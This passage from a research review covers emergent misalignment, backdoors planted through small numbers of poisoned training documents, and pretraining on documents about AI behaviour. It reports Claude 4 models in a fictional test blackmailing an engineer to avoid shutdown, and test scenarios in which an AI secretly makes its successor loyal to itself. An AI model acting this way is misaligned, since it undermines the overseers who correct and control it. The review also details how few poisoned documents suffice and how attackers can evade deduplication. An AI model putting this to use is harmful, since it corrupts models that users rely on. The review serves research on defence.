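Even fairly good examples can cause some misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and another on the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Both became misaligned, but the model trained on downvoted answers more so. Some of the effect may come from the model losing earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code is designed to subtract that part.

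Measures to prevent emergent misalignment may also weaken with more epochs. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalized changes in the internal features that drive emergent misalignment. This largely prevented it for one epoch, but it gradually returned when training continued.

### Answer length, format and hidden misalignment

Some results in this field depend on surface features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. At first the model seemed to recover, since about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment and the model stayed aligned even when the harmful training resumed.

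The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again after recovering. The difference in length had made the recovery look faster and more lasting than it was. They conclude that earlier work may have overstated how robust emergent misalignment is.

Their correction applies mainly to the recovery. Training on harmful financial advice still made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, and they say their results don't imply the effect is absent. They used a single model, mostly one dataset and eight questions, so they can't say how often answer length distorts other experiments. The recovery is less in doubt than its speed, because Askin and colleagues also found that aligned examples of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero, though they trained on thousands of examples, not 40.

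The format of the examples affects misalignment more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for help. With the same content, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in the code format. This may partly explain why small models became misaligned after training on bad advice in some experiments but not after training on insecure code in others.

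Li and colleagues could also predict which requests would bring out the misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on 822 requests from real users and measured how far each was from the average training example. The closer a request was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. So the effect of a few bad examples is broad, but it weakens as requests become less like the training data.

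A model can also pass standard tests and still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with harmless assistant conversations. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples. But when the instructions shared some elements with the insecure-code examples, GPT-4o became misaligned, and the effect grew with the amount of insecure code in its training data. The harmless examples had mostly confined the misalignment to a particular context, much like a backdoor. An attacker who plants poisoned fine-tuning data may want the same result.

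## Small numbers of poisoned documents

A poisoned document is a text that someone plants in training data to change a model's behaviour. The aim is often to create a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Few outsiders can access a developer's fine-tuning examples, but anyone can post text on the web, where most pretraining text comes from.

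Earlier pretraining experiments assumed an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, an attacker would need far fewer, and each extra pass through the corpus might strengthen the attack.

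### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained three models for each combination.

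The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. Its effect was measured by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger in the prompt. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

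| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 0.007%, 0.0035% or 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.0011% or 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of training data that was poisoned can't explain these results on its own. The attack failed in the smallest corpus, where 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens, but succeeded in the largest, where 250 documents made up a share about 17 times smaller.

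Souly and colleagues tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the "near-constant" number of poisoned documents needed could more than double from the smallest corpus to the largest without changing which runs succeeded. Their measurements during training suggest that it varies less than that. With 500 documents, the results for all the models overlapped throughout training, so the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus.

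### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is cheaper, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data much more while using the same model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for one epoch on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. The equation they fitted was

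success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. Under this equation, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only three or four. They caution that other equations could fit the same results. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly with a backdoor that made it answer in German. At 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples alike, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%.

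Smaller models that summarize computer code provide a counterexample. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models, keeping the number of poisoned examples at 20 while varying the size of the dataset. With 100,000 to 300,000 examples in total, the simplest backdoor they tested worked more than 60% of the time in two of the models. With 454,451 examples, it worked less than 3% of the time. In the third model, no backdoor worked, even with only 100,000 examples.

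The drop in the success rate in the largest run is more striking than the fact that the rate stayed above zero, which Wang and colleagues present as a success for the attacker. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the success rate with another type of trigger fell to 10% at one dataset size and was above 50% at most others. Twenty examples may also be close to the minimum that works on these models, in which case a little more clean data could be enough to weaken the attack. Either way, a number of poisoned examples that works with one amount of clean data doesn't always work with more.

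### Separate updates

Souly and colleagues studied timing by resuming the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published versions from different points in training. Here the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied how many samples in a batch were poisoned and how often a poisoned batch came up. The backdoor's success depended mostly on the total number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

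The exception was batches with a high concentration of poison, where the model needed more poisoned samples in total. Packing poisoned samples into fewer batches leaves fewer updates that push the model toward the backdoor, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn it. When they filled whole batches with poison, the backdoor was strong after four updates, which took about 4,100 samples.

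If the success of poisoning depends on how many updates include a poisoned document, repetition across epochs helps an attacker, because each epoch puts the same document into a new update. Several copies in one batch would share an update, but in a long pretraining run, a few hundred scattered documents nearly all land in different batches anyway.

Batch size also matters, but raising it can increase or decrease an attack's success. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, the average success rate fell from above 80% with one example per batch to below 5% with 32. The number of updates that included poisoned examples barely changed, so the rate probably fell because clean examples diluted each of those updates and because training involved far fewer updates overall.

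Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found nearly the reverse with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. Their backdoor never appeared with batch sizes of 16, 32 or 64, appeared in one of three runs with 128, and reached 24% in two of three runs with 256. The learning rate also has a large effect. In Souly and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. A figure such as 250 therefore applies to one kind of backdoor and one training recipe.

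### Fading under clean training

Backdoors fade when a model continues training on clean text. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. How quickly it fell depended on how the poisoned documents had been distributed, but Souly and colleagues draw no general rule from only three cases.

The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean ones. Placing them last worked well with 100 or more, but 20 were too few to install a backdoor, even though 20 were enough at the start of fine-tuning. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

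Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour removes it faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against, so removing a real backdoor would be harder than in this test. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor in their 72 pretrained models would survive post-training.

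### Why extra clean text seems to matter so little

These results appear to conflict with the dilution that Wei and colleagues found in the Hubble models. Existing experiments can test some of the possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each document. In most of the pretraining runs, the model grew along with the corpus, so better learning could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Other runs kept the model the same but used half or double the usual data. At both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the attack's success was similar across this fourfold range of clean text. The Llama results show a similar pattern over a hundredfold range. Model size therefore can't be the whole explanation, although nobody ran the half-and-double test on the two largest models.

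Another possibility is that 250 documents are enough to hide the effect of dilution. All 250 train the same behavior, so they should be compared with a Hubble text that has 256 copies rather than four or sixteen. At 256 copies, detection of planted passages was near-perfect even in the larger Hubble corpus. The gibberish backdoor was also far above its threshold at 250 documents. Dilution would be easier to detect between 100 and 250 documents, where the backdoor is only beginning to work.

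The spacing between poisoned documents may also matter. With 250 documents in 260 billion tokens, the average gap is about a billion tokens. If the memorization window that Zuo and colleagues measured in a small model applies here, the next poisoned document arrived before the model had forgotten much, even in the largest corpus. Close spacing can't be sufficient, because 100 documents failed in a corpus where the average gap was only 60 million tokens. But the possible effect of spacing is a reason for caution about much larger corpora. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the scale of Llama 3, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart on average, and no experiment has tested gaps that long.

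### Competing text

A more common explanation is that clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on clean text does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. By contrast, the opening words of an ordinary passage also appear in many other documents with different continuations, and training on those documents makes the model less likely to recall the passage verbatim.

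Backdoors fade slowly during clean training, although this explanation predicts that they shouldn't fade at all. General changes to the parameters seem to weaken them even when no text contradicts them. A lack of competing text may therefore explain why backdoors are less sensitive to dilution than recitation is, but it doesn't make them immune.

Clean text can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples whose trigger was a common first name. The examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 similar lists from an unaltered copy, without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

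In the poisoned examples, the name and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean examples show the same task without the name and without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the only candidate. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

backdoor strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and m is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, for clean examples of an unrelated kind, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists a change. As m grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the strength approaches 1 ÷ (1 + c/p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With their illustrative constants (a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula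 gives:

| Clean examples | Backdoor strength |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 76% |
| 1 million | 77% |

This is one way a constant count could arise, because past a certain point more clean data makes no difference. But the formula leaves out forgetting, and Clarke and colleagues treat it as a simplified hypothesis about fine-tuning. Their results also depart from it when there are few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate averaged about 17% with 25,000 clean examples and 1% with 200,000. They link the decline to batches that contain less than one poisoned example on average.

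### Different outcomes need different amounts

Part of the contrast may also arise because verbatim recall requires every token to be right, while almost any tokens count as gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a backdoor for one subtler behaviour, in which a command-line agent takes a harmful action. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor still worked after post-training on 20.0% of prompts, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The rate was only 0.8% with 0.01% poison and 1.4% with 0.0005%. Each result comes from a single run.

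General damage follows another pattern again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining text with corrupted text and measured perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity = C × (poisoned share)^a

If the loss curves smoothly upward around its lowest point, the exponent a should be 2. A small share of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to that share, and the loss rises with the square of the shift. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because training may stop before the model has learned fully from rare but important examples.

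The damage becomes negligible when poisoned tokens are a very small share of the training data, whatever the exact exponent. That fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor changed Pythia's scores on eight standard benchmarks by at most one percentage point. A developer who looks only at held-out loss or benchmarks would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents. The power law doesn't prove that general damage depends on the share of poisoned tokens rather than their number, because Halder and colleagues compared models with the same token budget, so both rose together.

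### What four epochs would add

The difference between the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data matters a great deal when a developer repeats the corpus. If 63 poisoned documents get into a corpus and the developer trains on it for four epochs, the model is exposed to poisoned documents 252 times, but their share of the training data is the same as in a single epoch.

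If only the poisoned share of the training data mattered, the extra epochs would add nothing. If the number of exposures matters, the effect depends on how much a model learns from repeats. If it learns as much from a repeated document as from a new one, the 63 documents would be equivalent to about 250, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor at every model size. If it learns nothing from repeats, they would count as only 63, fewer than the 100 that failed. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for whole corpora gives an equivalent of 234, but it describes held-out loss, and nobody has fitted such a formula to backdoors.

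If repeats work as well as new documents, heavier repetition further lowers the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. Under Olmo 3's limit of seven repeats for the best web pages, 36 poisoned documents would reach 252 exposures. If a developer trained 20 times on a small corpus in a language with little text, 13 would be enough. Repeating only part of the corpus also increases the share of training data made up by the poisoned documents in that part, which would help the attacker too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in such languages.

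### Repeated against distinct poisoned documents

A brief literature search found no pretraining experiment that compares repeated with distinct poisoned documents, and other experiments give only partial answers. A fairly small experiment could make the comparison by training one set of models on 252 different poisoned documents and another on 63 poisoned documents seen four times each, with the same clean text for both.

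Wang and colleagues trained the three code-summarizing models for ten epochs on 10,000 examples, five of them poisoned. In two of the models, the attack's success rate averaged less than 0.01% during the first three epochs, then rose sharply. The third model, CodeT5+, had a success rate above 90% at epoch 4 with the simplest type of trigger, after only 20 exposures to poisoned examples. Repetition evidently helped the attack, since the number and share of poisoned examples stayed the same.

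By epoch 10, however, the success rate in CodeT5+ had dropped to about 25%. Wang and colleagues think the model had memorized the five poisoned examples whole and so no longer responded to the trigger in unfamiliar code. They didn't test this directly, and the decline appeared only in some combinations of model and trigger. If they are right, later repeats can weaken the attack, and repeating the 63 documents in the example could have less effect than showing them once. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with 20 different poisoned examples seen once.

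Clarke and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in fine-tuning, with the number of updates almost equal:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Passes | Exposures to poison | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 72% and 77% in two sets of runs |
| 50,000 | 1 million | 1 | 50,000 | 84% |

Distinct examples worked only a little better than repeated ones, and with three runs in each set, some of the difference may be chance. But the success rate had nearly levelled off in this range, so the test could have missed a large difference between repeated and distinct examples. With the same clean data and ten passes, 1,500 poisoned examples had already given a 70% success rate. A test close to the minimum, where 400 poisoned examples gave 0% and 650 gave 33%, would be more informative.

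Graf and colleagues' pretraining runs offer some indirect evidence. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and mixed in short texts that favoured one company or product over a rival. Each run used only 40 such texts, so they had to repeat them many times to reach the intended share. They then measured how often the model preferred the favoured side on 20 new questions.

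They set the amount of poison by share, but multiplying each share by the length of the run gives the number of poisoned tokens. Some pairs of runs had nearly the same number at shares ten times apart:

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
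| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The effect follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. Each text is about 50 or 60 tokens long, so the first two runs repeated each one roughly a hundred times and the last two roughly a thousand times. The additional repeats still strengthened the preference, and it carried over to questions that were not in the training data.

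This suggests that repeated exposures add up in pretraining. It doesn't show what 40,000 different texts would have done, and the larger model again had the larger corpus. Post-training on clean conversations also removed much of the effect. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift in preference and the largest kept 14%.

### How much deduplication helps

Deduplication is an effective defence against an attacker who only makes copies. If a corpus contains 250 identical poisoned documents, removing exact duplicates leaves one, and the model is trained on it four times over four epochs. But deduplication doesn't prevent the repetition that the developer adds afterwards by training for multiple epochs. If the corpus instead contains 63 different poisoned documents, they all pass the filter, and four epochs produce 252 exposures.

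The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs were all different, so removing exact duplicates would not have removed any of them. Their result is therefore a count of distinct documents, and the number of distinct documents an attacker can get into a corpus is the better measure of the threat.

A filter that compares whole documents can miss identical text within them. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on web pages and tracked them through the steps that turn web pages into a training corpus. Document-level deduplication did not change how many comments survived, presumably because the rest of each page was different. Most pages don't accept comments, and filters for language and quality removed many of the pages that do. About 0.13% of pages would both accept a planted comment and carry it into the corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000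 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which makes the 250 figure less alarming.

Filters that detect repeated passages within pages could catch identical comments, but an attacker can evade them by rewording the message each time. Rewording also tends to help a model apply what it has learned, so this might strengthen the poison's effect too. None of these studies directly tests deduplication on reworded poison. A filter that compares meaning instead of wording might catch more, but it would also remove many legitimate pages that make the same point.

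Suspicious documents are hard to find when there are so few. Wang and colleagues tried spectral signatures, a common defence that searches a model's internal representations for outliers, but it found none of the 20 poisoned examples in their largest dataset. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that finding them may not be enough, because an auditor who trained a model on only the suspicious examples would have seen no German answers and might have judged the examples harmless.

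Developers who reword web text by machine before training on it may get some protection against poisoning as a side effect. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Rewording removed the gibberish kind that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning.

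## Pretraining on documents about how AI systems behave

The web contains many novels, news stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on this text might learn to expect AI systems to behave this way, and then do so itself when it acts as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is real, developers should also be able to use it to improve a model's behavior, by adding documents in which AI systems behave well to the training data.

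### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested both directions by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in what they learned about AI:

- The baseline trained on ordinary text.
- The filtered model trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating other pages.
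- The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or appear to comply while making it loyal to the AI system's own goals. The misaligned action usually gives the AI system some advantage, such as more power or a better chance of survival.

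Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety. For 2,671 of them, taken from blogs, essays and podcasts, the team generated matching training documents. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
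| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good conduct | 9% | 6% |

A model that guesses at random would score 50%, so the baseline's 45% is better read as a weak preference for the good action than as a strong tendency to misbehave. Likewise, 51% shows no clear preference rather than learned bad behavior. The 9% and 6% are far from chance and are the main evidence that the documents had an effect.

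### What the documents repeated

Each synthetic document described an AI system in one of the 2,671 scenarios, what it did, and why it rejected the alternative. The documents took many forms, including research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. On average, each scenario had 2,815 documents showing good conduct and 2,780 showing bad conduct, which gives

2,671 × (2,815 + 2,780) ≈ 14.9 million documents

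Tice and colleagues trained a model on 5.5 billion tokens of documents about AI systems behaving well, 5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The model saw each document about once on average, because the 7.5 million documents of this kind also total about 5.5 billion tokens. This estimate uses the average length in the full set of documents, which is roughly 736 tokens each and about 11 billion in total.

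The appendices describe how the team generated the documents but give no epoch count, and an average could hide some repetition. Later work by OpenAI provides weak evidence of repetition. OpenAI trained on the published midtraining documents and counted about 340 million tokens for each kind of conduct. If that was the whole midtraining set, 500 million tokens would be about one and a half passes. But OpenAI may have used only part of the set, and different models split text into tokens differently.

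Either way, the experiment mostly tests the effect of training a model on the same lesson in thousands of different forms, with about 2 million tokens for each scenario, rather than on exact copies. It is unknown how much of this text counts as new, since nobody has measured how similar the documents' gradients are. If any two documents about the same scenario had a gradient similarity of 0.1, the formula of Kazdan and colleagues would count the 7.5 million documents as about 27,000 independent ones.

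The experiment also doesn't show how many documents were needed. The team checked the models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining, and the rates usually settled early. At a 1% share, each interval contained only about 84 million tokens of synthetic text. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that far less data would have been enough.

### Adding the documents late

The best evidence on quantity comes from two models that trained on the documents only late in training. One had them only in its midtraining data. The other went through ordinary midtraining and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Both trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many as the model that trained on synthetic text throughout.

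All the models then went through the same post-training, with two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents. The last column gives the rate for models told that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

| When the model saw good conduct | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
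|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Last billion tokens only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Before post-training, adding the documents late in the run worked better than spreading ten times as many over the whole run. This fits the Hubble experiments, where models remembered planted texts best when the copies came last.

Post-training changed the ranking of the models. Without the instruction, the midtraining-only model then had only about half the remaining benefit of the model trained on the documents throughout. The claim that midtraining captures most of the benefit therefore holds for the model before post-training, but only partly for the assistant that people would use.

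The model trained on the documents last kept more of the benefit than the midtraining-only model, though both used the same amount of synthetic text. Its documents came later and made up half of the training text at that point, rather than 1%. It also trained for a billion more tokens, in an extra stage that began by raising the learning rate again. Any of these differences could have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

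### What lasted and what didn't

The gap between 9% and 34% is good evidence that a disposition from pretraining can survive post-training, at least on this test. Fine-tuning the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed the rates. Backdoors, by comparison, faded slowly when training continued on clean text.

The documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. When the team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the model trained on documents about good conduct did no better than the others. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven standard benchmarks of general ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%, although some of that drop could be chance because each condition had only one training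 run.

More thorough post-training might have narrowed the gap. Given the same instruction, two open models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. Neither had trained on these documents, but both had trained on more text and had fuller post-training. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, and their safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about AI systems seeking power. They blame this mismatch for the slight rise in misaligned choices after post-training in the models trained on documents showing good conduct.

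The result for the model trained on bad conduct throughout is the hardest to explain. After post-training with the instruction, the model chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. A simple account of self-fulfilling misalignment predicts a rate above the baseline's. Part of the improvement came before post-training, when the model's rate of misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, even though the share of bad examples hadn't changed.

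Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on bad behaviour early represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to remove. They found no obvious error in their setup to explain the result. Models that saw the bad examples late followed the expected pattern. They reached 67% and 74% before post-training, clearly worse than chance, and were still at 42% and 43% afterwards. So bad documents can do lasting harm, but apparently not in proportion to their number, since the harmful runs used less than a tenth as many.

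### Choosing an answer and acting on it

Picking option A over option B may not reveal much about how a model would act. Tice and colleagues concede that the test is simple and say that models of this size can't manage realistic tasks with tools and long instructions. They did check whether the questions were sensible. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models also scored much worse after developing emergent misalignment. These checks show that the questions have recognizable right answers, but a model could still recognize the right answer and do something else.

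The training documents were based on the test scenarios, but the model did just as well on the textbook scenarios, which had no corresponding documents. This rules out simple memorization of answers, although a single model wrote both sets of scenarios, in the same format and on overlapping subjects. The effect was weaker on measures less like the test scenarios. On a personality questionnaire, the good-conduct documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but made little difference to traits such as openness, and post-training removed most of the effect.

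Fiction also worked much less well than the documents based on the scenarios. The team tried adding two kinds of story in midtraining: 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, and 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with a made-up name. The researchers acknowledge that the scenario-based documents may have done better mainly because they resemble the test. They also point out that most of the tokens in a novel are about plot and scenery.

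OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested how the same documents affect behaviour. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about good conduct, another trained on 230,000 about bad conduct, and the third skipped this step. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

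On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behaviour. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model trained without these documents, so training on documents about AI safety at all may matter more than whether the AI in them ends up behaving well. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they worked as agents and had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks.

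This is strong evidence against assuming that a model that answers the two-choice questions well will also behave well. It is weaker evidence that such documents can't work, because OpenAI tested one kind of document at one point in training and notes that 340 million tokens may be too few. The model in the original study saw about sixteen times as many over all of training, though the number it saw in midtraining was not far above 340 million.

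### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic reports better results on behaviour, using different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known failure in a test with a fictional scenario. Claude 4 models with access to a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair, and they often tried to blackmail him.

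The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories, because safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hadn't covered such situations. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the instructions gave the AI system a name other than Claude.

They therefore trained models on new stories and documents before ordinary chat fine-tuning. Even 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, significantly reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, combined with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

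The stories themselves seem to have helped. Adding about 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and described the character's reasons. The two kinds of fiction that did poorly in Tice and colleagues' experiments were longer, averaging about 12,000 and 169,000 tokens. Long plots may dilute the lesson, although the models and tests also differed.

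The blackmail rate fell as the corpus grew and was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest size tried. The smaller corpora were not random samples of the larger ones, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues give corpus sizes but not the number of epochs, so their trend doesn't show whether repeating fewer documents more often would have worked as well.

Models trained on the constitution documents also stayed ahead of the comparison model during reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which improved all the models. OpenAI found that the effect of its documents mostly disappeared during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Perhaps later training preserves a disposition when it rewards something similar, but the results could also differ because the two companies used different documents, models and tests.

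Training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advised people on ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training it on documents, and improved its behaviour more. Three million tokens of these conversations brought its misbehaviour close to zero, about the same as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The conversations also helped more on a broader audit.

A lower blackmail rate shows that training improved behaviour in one kind of situation that the training data didn't describe. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. They also say the same methods may become less effective as models grow more capable, although they have seen no sign of this yet.

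### A few conflicting examples

Post-training in the studies above mostly either did not address the behaviour in question or supported it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined what happens when post-training conflicts with that behaviour.

The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter that shares the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In later assignments where the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

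Then they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse also worked, but the effect was smaller. A model trained on documents about saving money went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%.

The 164 examples contain fewer than 100,000 tokens. Fine-tuning in these experiments ran for two to four epochs, so the model had 328 to 656 exposures to them in total. This small repeated set determined the model's behaviour against a corpus about two thousand times its size. That is less surprising given that the 164 examples fit only one motive, while the other 8,028 fit either and so leave the choice to what the model learned in earlier training.

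Both versions of the model had learned the charter and endorsed it about equally often in conversation, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in smaller models and with up to a billion tokens of documents.

They also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. They fine-tuned on examples that clearly followed five of the charter's seven clauses, so only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air complied with those two clauses 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing a clerk applying the two clauses with documents that only described this in general terms. Most of these results come from one training run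 each in one artificial setting, and the researchers expect that leading companies have better methods.

Even training on unrelated examples can erase the effect of a small corpus. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that link being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favors the document-trained model, which was trained on 5 million relevant tokens, while the other was trained on 190,000. After further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, the advantage disappeared.

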